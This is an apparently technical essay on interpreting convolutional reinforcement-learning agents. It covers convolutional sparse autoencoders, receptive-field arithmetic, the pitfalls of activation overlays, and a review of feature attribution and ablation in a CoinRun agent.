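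Suppose the feature map has a single channel, the atom is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and an object produces the values 1, 1 at two neighbouring positions. The correct code is 1.41 at one placement of the atom and zero elsewhere. The dot products of the atom with the input are 0.71, 1.41, 0.71 at three successive placements. A bias that removes the two outer activations must subtract 0.71, which also halves the correct latent. Doubling the encoder's weights and bias restores its value, but an object half as strong then produces no activation. ISTA with $\lambda = 0$ and $L = 2$ gives 0.10, 1.27, 0.10 after ten steps. With more steps it gets closer to the correct code, whatever the object's strength.

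Ten steps is slow for an approximate answer to such an easy problem. Gregor and LeCun note that even FISTA, a faster variant, may need several dozen. They therefore unroll ISTA into a network that performs a small fixed number of steps, and train its matrices and thresholds so that its output matches the optimal codes. A similar network based on coordinate descent cut computation tenfold at equal error. *Learned Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2017) extends the unrolled encoder to convolutions and adds a linear convolutional decoder, which makes the whole network an autoencoder.

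When training can change the encoder freely, its filters may not match the atoms. *Scalable Convolutional Dictionary Learning with Constrained Recurrent Sparse Auto-encoders* (Tolooshams, Dey and Ba, 2018) describes an encoder that prevents this mismatch by running about 200 steps of FISTA using only the decoder's filters. In a simulation of electrodes recording three neurons, the autoencoder's only trainable parameters were three filters of 45 numbers each, or 135 in total. It recovered the shapes of the three neurons' signals from noisy recordings.

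In the follow-up, *Deep Residual Autoencoders for Expectation Maximization-inspired Dictionary Learning*, Tolooshams, Dey and Ba (2019) argue that a convolutional autoencoder with untied weights does not, strictly speaking, learn a dictionary. In their simulations, an earlier untied design failed to find the true filters. They attribute this to both the untied weights and insufficiently sparse codes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tying. Most SAEs today have untied weights. Their atoms still add up to the reconstruction, but the codes may be far from the sparsest possible for those atoms.

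Running 200 steps per map would take roughly 400 times as much compute as one pass of a convolutional encoder, since each step both decodes and encodes. This is practical because the feature maps are small. Another drawback is that competition spreads across the map. Two 3 × 3 atoms can overlap when their centres are two positions apart, so influence travels two positions further with each step after the first. After five steps, a change in one corner of a 10 × 10 board can alter a latent in the opposite corner. A TopK budget pooled over the map has the same drawback, which can be removed by using a fixed threshold instead. Removing the competition from ISTA would also remove the reason for using it.

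### Why patches produce shifted copies

A simpler method is to cut 3 × 3 neighbourhoods out of the feature maps and train an ordinary SAE on these vectors of 288 numbers. Image researchers did the same with patches of pixels for years. Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition* that this method encodes overlapping patches separately, so the codes are highly redundant when the filters slide across an image.

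The dictionary also becomes redundant. A randomly cut patch can contain the same edge near its top, middle or bottom, and a patch dictionary cannot shift an atom, so it needs a separate atom for each case. Makhzani and Frey show this in filters trained on 11 × 11 patches of small photographs, where several atoms represent one horizontal edge at different heights. On a feature map, a feature that occupies one position can sit in any of the nine cells of a 3 × 3 patch, so it needs nine atoms. Away from the border, each position also lies in nine patches, so a single occurrence activates nine latents.

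In convolutional training, the code must reconstruct the whole map at once, so a single copy of an atom can account for a feature, and a second copy would only add to the sparsity penalty. The latents' maps record where a pattern occurs, so the atoms need to represent only the pattern itself. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found that patch training produced almost only oriented edges, whereas convolutional training also produced detectors for corners, crosses, gratings and spots with a contrasting surround.

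The convolutional winner-take-all autoencoder of Makhzani and Frey replaces ISTA with a deeper encoder. Two or three layers of 5 × 5 convolutions with ReLUs compute the latent maps, the winner-take-all rules set most of the activations to zero, and a single linear layer with 11 × 11 atoms reconstructs the image. The extra layers give the encoder more computation for determining which latents should stay active. After training, Makhzani and Frey turn off the sparsity rules and use the plain ReLU outputs, pooled over small regions, as inputs to a classifier.

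Results against patch-based training were mixed. With 64 filters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a linear classifier reached 68.9% accuracy on the convolutional codes and 62.3% on those of a patch-trained clustering method. On photographs of house numbers, the patch-trained method reached 90.6% and the single-stage convolutional one 88.5%. On handwritten digits, too little sparsity produced atoms that were fragments of strokes, and too much produced atoms too specific to split a digit into parts.

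### From pixels to activations

To apply this to an agent, the channels of the feature map take the place of the image's colours. The encoder is a 3 × 3 convolution from $C$ channels to $n$ latents,

$$z_{i,j,m} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_m + \sum_{u,v,c} W_{m,u,v,c}\, a_{i+u,\,j+v,\,c}\Big),$$

and the decoder is a transposed convolution that adds up every atom covering a position,

$$\hat{a}_{i,j,c} = b_c + \sum_{m}\sum_{u,v} D_{m,u,v,c}\, z_{i-u,\,j-v,\,m},$$

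with $u$ and $v$ running from −1 to 1. Like a shared dictionary, this design is translation equivariant away from the border.

With 512 latents and 32 channels, the encoder and decoder have 294,912 weights, nine times as many as a shared dictionary. A million Sokoban frames supply about 11,000 activation values per weight, which is ample compared with 960 for the per-location design. The expansion factor to compare with that of a shared dictionary is 16, because each latent can be active at every position and the code for a whole map is therefore 16 times as large as the map. Dividing the 512 latents by the 288 numbers in an atom gives only 1.8, but this ignores the use of each latent at many positions.

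The edge of the grid causes a small distortion. Atoms must be centred on the grid, so nine placements of an atom cover an interior position but only four cover a corner. Atoms centred at the edge also lose the part that extends past it. Fewer placements can therefore contribute to reconstructing a border position, and the latents there may take different values from latents for the same pattern in the middle.

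A per-position TopK is poorly suited to atoms that extend over several positions. If one atom explains a whole 3 × 3 block, the latents at the other eight positions should be inactive, but TopK still activates $k$ latents at each. An L1 penalty or a limit on the total number of active latents across the map avoids this.

No one seems to have published an SAE with convolutional atoms for a reinforcement-learning agent, although it would be easy to miss one published under another name. We therefore have to use small examples and related designs to judge whether such atoms suit agents.

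### One object at two positions

Suppose a one-dimensional feature map has two channels, and an object at position $p$ produces $(1,0)$ at $p$ and $(0,1)$ at $p+1$. A shared dictionary has only pointwise atoms, which cover a single position, so it needs both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as atoms and activates two latents for each object. An atom of width 2 that contains both vectors, scaled to length 1, represents the object with one active latent of value $\sqrt{2}$.

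| Atoms | Active latents per object | L1 penalty | Possible placements of the pattern in the atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Width 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Width 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |

This particular atom is easy to place because shifting it by one position puts $(1,0)$ where the object produces $(0,1)$. These vectors are orthogonal, so even a one-pass encoder gives zero at the neighbouring placements. When two objects are side by side, their patterns overlap at one position, where the map holds $(1,1)$, and two latents still reconstruct it exactly. The width-2 atom does worse if the agent sometimes produces $(1,0)$ without the $(0,1)$ that normally follows, because the dictionary then also needs a pointwise pattern for the exceptions.

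An atom of width 3 is one position wider than the pattern, so it can hold the pattern on the left, as $(1,0),(0,1),(0,0)$ (atom A), or on the right, as $(0,0),(1,0),(0,1)$ (atom B). If latents are indexed by the centre of the atom, then for an object at $p$, the latent for A is active at $p+1$ and the latent for B at $p$. The reconstructions and penalties are identical, so both atoms give the same loss. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed could learn different atoms, and their maps for the same object would then be offset from each other by one position.

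One SAE can also learn both A and B. It can then use A for some objects and B for others, or both at once in any proportion, because any non-negative values that sum to $\sqrt{2}$ give the same loss. Convolutional training makes shifted copies unnecessary, but the SAE can still learn them when the atom is larger than the pattern. In two dimensions, a pattern of $h \times w$ positions fits into a $K \times K$ atom in $(K-h+1)(K-w+1)$ ways. A pair of neighbouring squares therefore fits into a 3 × 3 atom in six ways, and a single square in nine.

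The ambiguity matters because people read latent maps as maps. It would be hard to tell apart from the real displacement in the Sokoban agent, which represents some features one square away from where they belong. A partial remedy is to compute the centre of mass of each atom,

$$(\bar{u}_m, \bar{v}_m) = \sum_{u,v} (u,v)\,\lVert D_{m,u,v} \rVert_2^2,$$

and to shift the latent's map by it. Atom A has half its squared length at offset −1 and half at 0, so its centre of mass is at −0.5, and that of B is at 0.5. Both latents then point to $p + 0.5$, the middle of the pattern. Duplicates can be found by comparing atoms at every relative shift rather than only in place. Choosing the smallest atom that reconstructs the map well reduces both problems.

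### A convolutional encoder with pointwise atoms

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a halfway design, which they call a transcoder. Its encoder takes in a neighbourhood, but its atoms cover one position:

$$h_{i,j,m} = b_m + \sum_{u,v,c} W_{m,u,v,c}\, a_{i+u,\,j+v,\,c}, \qquad z_{i,j} = \mathrm{TopK}(h_{i,j}), \qquad \hat{a}_{i,j} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{i,j} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

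TopK applies at each position separately. If the encoder's kernel has size 1, the design becomes a standard SAE with a shared dictionary. With 3 × 3 kernels on the Sokoban map, it would have about 164,000 parameters, five times as many as the shared dictionary. Nearly all of them would be in the encoder.

Because the decoder is pointwise, a latent must fire at the position it helps to reconstruct, so the location is no longer ambiguous. The halfway design still needs two latents for the object in the one-dimensional example, but it may improve the choice of latents. When a layer represents more features than it has channels, several combinations of atoms can fit one vector about equally well, and the neighbouring vectors may help determine which combination is right.

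Zhou and colleagues trained their transcoder on DINOv3, a large image model, at a layer whose feature map has 768 channels on a 16 × 16 grid. They used a million photographs, kept 64 latents per position, and stopped training when the explained variance reached 0.85. Their experiments compare methods of illustrating a latent rather than encoders. Their method steers an image generator towards pictures that activate a chosen latent. Human raters scored how clear the shared concept was in each latent's pictures. Over 100 latents, this method averaged 2.92 out of 4, while two earlier methods averaged 1.92 and 1.95.

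A smaller pilot compared latents with single channels, using the same image generator and an AI model as the rater. The latents averaged 2.90 and the channels 2.24. This supports the use of a sparse dictionary but doesn't show whether the wider encoder helped, since a kernel of size 1 might have scored just as well. The steering also reduces each latent's map to one number, a weighted sum of its maximum and mean. That number doesn't depend on where the latent fires, so the ratings couldn't show whether a latent fires in the wrong place.

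### Patterns that belong to the game

The main objection to larger encoders and atoms is that they can capture regularities in the game's images that the agent's next layer doesn't use. Anything that makes neighbouring vectors predictable from each other helps an SAE lower its training loss.

In Sokoban, for example, walls form straight runs, so three wall squares in a row are common. If the agent writes the same unit vector at each square, pointwise atoms have a total L1 penalty of 3, while one atom for the whole run has a penalty of $\sqrt{3}$. The SAE will favour a "horizontal wall" atom even if the agent handles every wall square separately. A researcher might then report that the agent detects horizontal walls, even though the pattern comes from the level generator.

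A different risk with a wide encoder is that it may compute features the agent hasn't. If the agent's vector at a box's square is the same whether or not a target lies beside it, a 1 × 1 encoder can't distinguish the two situations, but a 3 × 3 encoder can, because the target shows up in the neighbouring vector. The 3 × 3 encoder could therefore learn a "box beside target" latent at a layer where the agent hasn't computed that relation. Reconstruction neither rewards nor penalises this distinction. A deeper encoder can compute more of its own features, which is a drawback of the winner-take-all design as a tool for interpretation. One check is to keep the vector at a position fixed and swap in neighbours from other frames. If the latent changes, part of its information comes from the neighbours.

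Convolutional atoms also need a test of whether the agent treats each atom's pattern as a unit. Suppose the SAE reconstructs the direct input to the agent's next convolution. Because convolution is linear, removing an atom changes that layer's output, before any nonlinearity, by the sum of the changes from removing its nine vectors one at a time. The agent can therefore respond to the pattern as a whole only through a later nonlinearity. To test for this, one can remove the whole atom, then each of its nine vectors separately, and compare the effects after the next ReLU or on the action probabilities. If the separate effects add up to the effect of removing the whole atom, there is no evidence that the agent treats the pattern as a unit, and pointwise atoms would describe it just as well.

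A large joint effect is evidence for the atom, though the nonlinearity can also make effects non-additive for reasons unrelated to the pattern. Random groups of nine vectors with the same lengths would be a useful baseline.

### Spatial patterns from the weights

One can also look for spatial patterns in the agent's weights, where the game's images can't create patterns that the layer doesn't compute. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, do this by changing the agent. In place of a convolution followed by a ReLU, they multiply the outputs of two convolutions. Write $x$ for the patch of the feature map under the filters, flattened into one vector, and $u$ and $v$ for the two filters of one output channel. The output is

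$$(u \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = x^{\top} Q\, x, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{2}\big(uv^{\top} + vu^{\top}\big).$$

For a direction that combines several output channels, $Q$ is the weighted sum of their matrices. It is symmetric, so it has orthogonal eigenvectors $f_k$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, and

$$x^{\top} Q\, x = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (f_k \cdot x)^2 .$$

Each $f_k$ has the shape of a convolutional atom, for instance 3 × 3 × 32, and Oozeer and colleagues call it an eigenfilter. When an eigenfilter matches the patch, it raises the output if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers the output if its eigenvalue is negative. The weights fix each eigenfilter's position relative to the output, so the placement ambiguity doesn't arise.

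They trained a simplified IMPALA network and its bilinear counterpart on the easy levels of four Procgen games: Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball. The bilinear agents performed about as well and sometimes better. In Maze, where a mouse looks for cheese, they trained linear probes to detect cheese at one position, (8, 14), using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 with no cheese. Probes on most layers other than the gated ones scored nearly perfectly. The dataset had no mazes with cheese elsewhere, so these scores don't establish that a probe responds only to that position.

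A probe assigns a weight to every channel at every position. Oozeer and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to split these weights into pairs of a channel direction and a spatial pattern. The first pair explained 30% of the variance, and it took 16 to explain 90%, so the cheese signal isn't confined to one direction. They then decomposed the preceding bilinear layer for the first channel direction. The top positive eigenfilter responded to various maze patterns, most strongly to the cheese. The top negative eigenfilter cancelled much of the response to the other patterns, which made the cheese stand out. Neither eigenfilter alone is a clean cheese detector, so an SAE that assigned a latent to each might produce two features that are hard to interpret.

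The ablations are less informative than they first appear. Keeping the two largest eigenfilters for each output channel, in all convolutional layers at once, restored the agent's full performance. But for a single channel, $Q$ is built from only two vectors, and its non-zero eigenvalues can only be

$$\frac{1}{2}\big(u \cdot v \pm \lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert\big).$$

Keeping two eigenfilters therefore removes nothing, so the recovery follows from the algebra. Oozeer and colleagues observe that single channels have just two non-zero eigenvalues and call this basis uninformative. Their other tests, which used 20 mazes, are more informative. With one eigenfilter per channel, the agent still solved its mazes but made some wrong moves, and with none it ran out of time. When only the last bilinear convolution was removed, it still solved mazes, but more slowly.

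This route requires an agent with bilinear layers, so it doesn't apply to the ReLU agents that most researchers already have. But it could help test convolutional atoms. In a bilinear agent, adding an atom $d$ to a patch changes a channel's output by $2\,x^\top Q\,d + d^\top Q\,d$, which is zero if $Qd = 0$. One could fit a convolutional SAE to the agent's feature maps and compute $Qd$ for every atom, every output channel and every shift at which the atom overlaps the filter. If all of these are close to zero for an atom, it describes something in the maps that has little effect on the next layer's output.

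## Tracing a feature back to a place in the observation

An SAE on a feature map produces a small map for each latent, showing where on the grid the latent is active. To name the latent, researchers usually enlarge this map to the size of the observation and lay it over the game frame as a heat map. If the bright spot falls on a box, they call the latent a "box" latent.

### What the overlay assumes

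Enlarging the last feature map of the usual Procgen network to the size of the frame turns each of its 8 × 8 positions into a block of 8 × 8 pixels. Reading the enlarged map as an explanation assumes that each position corresponds to its own block of the frame and that the pixels in that block caused the activation.

In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) reject both assumptions for a family of image classifiers that justify each decision by matching parts of the picture to stored examples. The enlargement treats all networks with the same grid size alike, even if their architectures connect pixels to grid positions differently. Smooth interpolation also turns 64 numbers into 4,096, which non-experts can mistake for separate scores for each pixel.

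Pham and Cangelosi, in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, calculate how far the overlay shifts things in agents that play Atari games. In an unpadded layer with filters of width $L$ and stride $S$ on a frame of width $W$, the filter window for position $m$ starts at pixel $mS$, but the enlarged map puts it at

$$\frac{mS}{1 + (S - L)/W}.$$

The two agree for every $m$ only if $S = L$, which means neighbouring windows don't overlap. Stacking layers increases the shift. The original deep Q-network for Atari has filters of width 8, 4 and 3 with strides of 4, 2 and 1, and reduces an 84-pixel frame to a 7 × 7 grid. Neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart in the frame, but 12 pixels apart in the overlay. The pixels that feed into the last position in a row are centred 12 pixels to the left of where the overlay places that position, and those that feed into the first are centred 12 pixels to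 the right.

Pham and Cangelosi avoid the problem by building an agent whose first two layers have non-overlapping windows, so that each position depends on a single 6 × 6 block of pixels. On its own, this design scored worse over 57 games than conventional networks, but it scored about the same once ordinary convolutions were added after those layers. The approach is useful for training a new agent but doesn't help explain an existing one.

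### Receptive-field arithmetic

The second assumption depends on the receptive field. Let $r_l$ be its width in pixels after layer $l$, and $j_l$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions. For a layer with filter width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$,

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l, \qquad r_0 = j_0 = 1.$$

A filter of width 3 spans two more positions than a filter of width 1, and each extra position extends its reach by $j_{l-1}$ pixels of the observation. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) works through the recursion for the full IMPALA network. Each of the network's three blocks has one convolution, one pooling of stride 2 and four more convolutions, all of width 3.

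| Block | After the first convolution | After pooling | After four more convolutions | Spacing of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 21 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 29 | 61 | 4 |
| 3 | 69 | 77 | 141 | 8 |

The last receptive field is 141 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the 64-pixel frame. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its location. With one row of padding on each side in every layer, the field of position $u$ runs from pixel $8u - 70$ to $8u + 70$. For every $u$ from 0 to 7, this range includes all pixels from 0 to 63. Each of the 64 positions can therefore depend on every pixel of the frame, so the receptive field can't be used to narrow down which pixels affect a feature at a given position.

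The same formula shows that the overlay is slightly shifted. The receptive field of position $u$ is centred on pixel $8u$, while the enlarged block is centred on $8u + 3.5$. Some software pads the pooling layers only at the far edge, which moves the receptive field's centre to $8u + 7$, so the overlay is off by 3.5 pixels in the opposite direction.

The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied fits this arithmetic. It has 15 convolutional layers in three blocks of five and receives 64 × 64 images. Filters of width 3 with 64, 128 and 128 channels, four times the usual numbers, give about 3.6 million parameters, close to the 3.5 million that the paper reports. The channels that track the cheese come after the first residual block of the second block, where the grid is 16 × 16 and the receptive field is 29 + 8 + 8 = 45 pixels wide. The maze has 25 × 25 squares, so the receptive field is nearly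 18 squares wide and high, and an activation at the cheese could depend on a large part of the maze around it.

In the Sokoban agent, counting layers is unnecessary, because the pool-and-inject mechanism sends information from every square to every other.

### The effective receptive field

Most pixels in a large receptive field have little influence on the activation. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li et al., 2017) explains this by counting paths. With two one-dimensional layers of width 3, each output position depends on five pixels. Three paths lead to it from the middle pixel, two from each of that pixel's neighbours and one from each end. With more layers, the path counts approach a Gaussian whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers. The theoretical receptive field grows linearly, so the influential part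 takes up a shrinking share of it.

If every layer spreads influence evenly over its window, extending their formula to strides gives a variance of

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_l \frac{k_l^2 - 1}{12}\; j_{l-1}^2 .$$

For the last IMPALA map, $\sigma$ is about 16 pixels, or two grid positions, and for the maze agent's layer it is about 6 pixels. Both figures are rough because the calculation treats max pooling as averaging and ignores the residual connections. Luo and colleagues show that such connections shrink the effective field and that training enlarges it. They trained a residual network with a theoretical field of 74 × 74 pixels on 32 × 32 photographs. Its effective field grew considerably during training but still did not fill the image.

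To measure the effective field, one sets the gradient to 1 at a single position and 0 at all others, propagates it back to the pixels, and averages the result over many inputs. For a latent, the propagation starts at the SAE's encoder. Positive and negative gradients can cancel in the average, so *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) sets negative values to zero before summing the gradients. Taking absolute values instead would also keep the pixels that suppress a latent.

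Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured a unit's receptive field without gradients. They covered each image with an 11 × 11 patch at about 5,000 positions, one at a time, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They then centred the maps of these changes on the unit's position and averaged them over the images that activated the unit most. In the last convolutional stage of a scene classifier, the measured fields were 72 pixels wide on average, compared with a theoretical width of 195. With the same patch spacing, a 64-pixel game frame needs only 324 covered copies.

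Both methods produce averages, so a latent with a narrow effective field over thousands of frames can still depend on a distant object in the one frame that a researcher wants to explain.

### Three questions about location

Suppose that, in the game Heist, a latent is active at a locked door because the player has picked up the matching key, which the game shows in a corner of the screen. The latent changes the agent's action only when the player stands at a junction that leads to the door. The feature's location could then mean where the latent is active, which pixels make it active, or where its activity changes the action. Finding each of these requires a different method.

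The overlay shows where the latent is active, preferably with visible blocks instead of smooth interpolation and with the receptive field's centre at the right pixel. It can still mislead about the number of objects because, as Pham and Cangelosi note, an object in the overlap of several filter windows can produce activations at several positions. With convolutional atoms, it is also ambiguous where each atom's centre lies. Above all, a bright spot on an object shows only that the latent correlates with the object.

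**Which pixels make it active.** One method is gradient attribution, which computes

$$\frac{\partial z_{i,j,m}}{\partial x_p}$$

for every pixel $p$ of one particular frame. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the pixel, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing an object. Suppose a latent rises with an object's brightness up to 1 and then stays constant. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, although the latent would switch off if the object disappeared. An inactive latent also has a gradient of zero under ReLU, so gradients can't explain why a latent failed to fire.

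Erasing an object and running the agent again tests the larger change directly. But a grey patch is unlike anything in the game, and the agent may react to it. A better option in games is to draw the same level without the object, as Mini and colleagues did when they compared the maze agent's activations on identical mazes with and without cheese. Even a clean erasure can miss a cause, because if either of two coins is enough to keep a latent active, removing one has no effect. If the agent has memory, the object also has to be absent throughout the episode, or the hidden state may still hold information about it.

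Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues computed gradients of an agent's outputs with respect to the pixels in the game Starpilot. The pixels that affected the value estimate covered large parts of the scene, while those that affected the policy were more concentrated, especially at high resolution in a network that averages over positions before the head. These gradients combine the effects of every route from the pixels to the output, so they don't show what any one latent contributes.

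**Where its activity changes the action.** To find out, one changes the latent at a single position and leaves the rest of the map alone:

$$a'_{i,j} = a_{i,j} + (z'_{i,j,m} - z_{i,j,m})\,d_m .$$

Adding only the difference leaves the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, so the error can't cause the change in behaviour. Repeating the edit at every position and recording the action probabilities gives a map of effects, which can look quite different from the overlay. The work on the Heist agent also used single-position edits.

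Mini and colleagues made such an edit without an SAE. They changed one of 32,768 activations, setting channel 55 to +5.5 at one position, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. The match is approximate because each grid position covers about 1.6 maze squares in each direction. They measured success by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path to the target. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven cheese-tracking channels. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the agent must have other ways of locating it.

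The researchers also replaced the eleven channels with their values from another maze. This changed the most likely action at a fork between the cheese and the top-right corner in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This is better evidence that the channels carry the cheese's location than the test with +5.5, because it uses activations that the agent produces itself. They tuned +5.5 by hand on one maze, and a large artificial value can have effects that the latent never has in play.

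A null result from a single position is weak evidence. If an object activates a latent at four neighbouring positions, switching off one may do nothing because the other three remain active. It makes sense to repeat the edit on the whole patch before concluding that the latent has no effect there.

### Latents whose causes lie elsewhere

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tested how closely the place where a latent fires matches the pixels that cause it to fire. They trained SAEs on each layer of the vision transformer in CLIP, a large image model, and traced each activation back to the patches of the input. One latent, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but the attribution pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the latent fired only if there was also a frowning face. Someone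 who looked only at the activation overlay would have described the latent as responding to the floor.

The researchers checked the attributions by restoring patches to a blank image in order of importance. The latents recovered faster when patches were ranked by attribution than when they were ranked by the latent's own activation. The researchers also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Latents that fired in a different place from their causes were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22. That figure comes from around 14 latents and a subjective judgement, which the researchers acknowledge, so the trend across layers is more reliable than the percentage.

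The percentage shouldn't be applied to convolutional agents. Self-attention in a transformer can move information between any two patches in one layer, whereas a 3 × 3 convolution moves it by at most one position. Across stacked convolutions, fewer paths connect positions that are farther apart. Features should therefore activate far from their cause less often, particularly in early layers, where the receptive field strictly limits the distance.

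Smaller separations between an activation's location and the pixels that influence it do occur. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested convolutional classifiers of the kind that Carmichael and colleagues criticise. They drew a box around the region with the highest activation and searched for changes to the pixels outside it that would reduce the activation. In one of their examples, the activation fell by 75%. In another, the highlighted region moved to a different part of the picture. Because the search looks for the most damaging change, these results don't show how strongly outside pixels usually affect the activation.

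In game agents, the risk that a latent activates far from the input that caused it depends on the layer and the architecture. The last IMPALA map has no firm limit on this distance. In the Sokoban agent, pool-and-inject has a similar reach to attention, which is a separate issue from that agent's one-square displacements. For any latent that matters to a conclusion, I would report the share of its attribution that falls within one or two grid positions of the activation. If that share is low, the overlay alone is a poor basis for naming the latent.

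### Objects in a CoinRun agent

Hilton and colleagues (2020) combined most of these methods in a study of CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids enemies and buzzsaws and collects a coin at the end of each level. They trained an agent without memory for about 2 billion time steps. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted for time.

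They simplified the IMPALA network to five convolutional layers with no residual connections to make it easier to interpret. Most recognisable objects appeared in the third layer. By the recursion above, each position in that layer has a receptive field 24 pixels wide, and neighbouring positions are 2 pixels apart. Overlays on this layer are therefore much more reliable than overlays on the last map of the usual network.

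Their dictionary came from non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). They collected a few thousand observations, flattened the spatial axes, and arranged the activations in a matrix $A$ with one row for each position of each observation and one column for each channel. NMF then finds smaller non-negative matrices with

$$A \approx ZD,$$

where the rows of $D$ are directions in channel space and $Z$ contains their strengths. This is a shared dictionary in all but name, since the same directions apply at every position. It differs from an SAE in having no sparsity penalty and only 16 directions for 32 channels, so it can't separate more features than there are channels. The directions turned out to be nearly aligned with single channels.

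The researchers labelled each direction by looking at the patches of frames where it was most active. They found coins, buzzsaws, the ends of platforms, corners of boxes, walls and the edges of the screen. Some directions had mixed labels, such as "agent or enemy moving right". Generating images that maximise an activation works well on photograph classifiers, but here it produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer.

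The coin direction shows why position can matter even with a shared dictionary. It responded strongly to coins and also to a white square in the top-left corner, where the game shows the player's speed as two small squares. The white square means that the player is running right at full speed. Looking at the strongest examples for each position separately revealed this second meaning, which a single list for the whole map could easily have missed.

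### From objects to the value estimate

The researchers then asked which activations influenced the value estimate. Let $F(a)$ be the value that the rest of the network computes from the activations $a$ of this layer. Integrated gradients, the method they used, averages the gradient while scaling the activations up from zero:

$$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha ,$$

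where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The attributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, so they divide the value estimate among the positions and channels. The average also picks up an effect that has levelled off by the time the activation reaches its full size, which an ordinary gradient would miss.

Applying NMF to these attributions, after separating positive and negative parts, gave more relevant directions than applying it to the activations. With NMF set to four directions, they corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or enemies moving right. In one frame, ten combinations of position and channel made up more than 80% of the total attribution. The researchers blurred the displayed attributions so that the coloured area would reflect their strength, which lost some spatial precision.

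The sign of an attribution can be misleading. Coins usually raised the value and enemies lowered it, but in one frame a buzzsaw had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations between objects cause this. If coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a level, the network can add 1% to the value for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with the same total. In the second case, the attribution to the wall would be negative even though the wall is favorable.

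### Failures and edits

The agent failed about one level in 200. Many failures came from its lack of memory. In one case, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent had moved too far right in the air by the time the buzzsaw reappeared. In another, the platform where it was about to land moved below the visible area. Random sampling of actions also often contributed.

A search for moments when outcomes differed sharply from the value estimate showed that the network sometimes misidentified objects. In one case, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% when the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

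The researchers chose these cases by hand, so they also tested their reading by editing the network. For a direction $v$, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

which removes the component along $v$ at every position before the next convolution. If $v$ really represents buzzsaws, the agent should start running into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

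| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit is very specific, but the enemy edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around. Neither edit shows where on the screen the feature matters, since both act on all positions at once.

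The last row shows how complete the first edit was. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, while removing the direction raised it by about 12, or 39% as much, so the agent must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure increased that share to about 50% before other abilities suffered. An SAE might find the other ways, but a convincing "buzzsaw" latent would need the same comparison with invisible buzzsaws before anyone could call it the agent's only buzzsaw detector.

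### Diverse levels and interpretable features

Hilton and colleagues found recognisable objects only in agents trained on many levels. They hypothesise that a network usually develops readable features for one kind of thing, such as objects or textures, if and only if its training data varies enough in that respect. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects but has few distinct visual patterns, which would explain why objects were easier to interpret than the features in earlier layers.

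To test the idea, they varied the number of levels and trained two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of eight features per agent were interpretable. The table's values are averages over the two agents, and those in the last column are also averaged over the two researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
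| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Agents that generalised better had more interpretable features, but the judgements were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, the two researchers gave scores of 52.5% and 8.75%. They could sometimes guess from the value curves how many levels an agent had been trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The authors call the hypothesis highly unproven.

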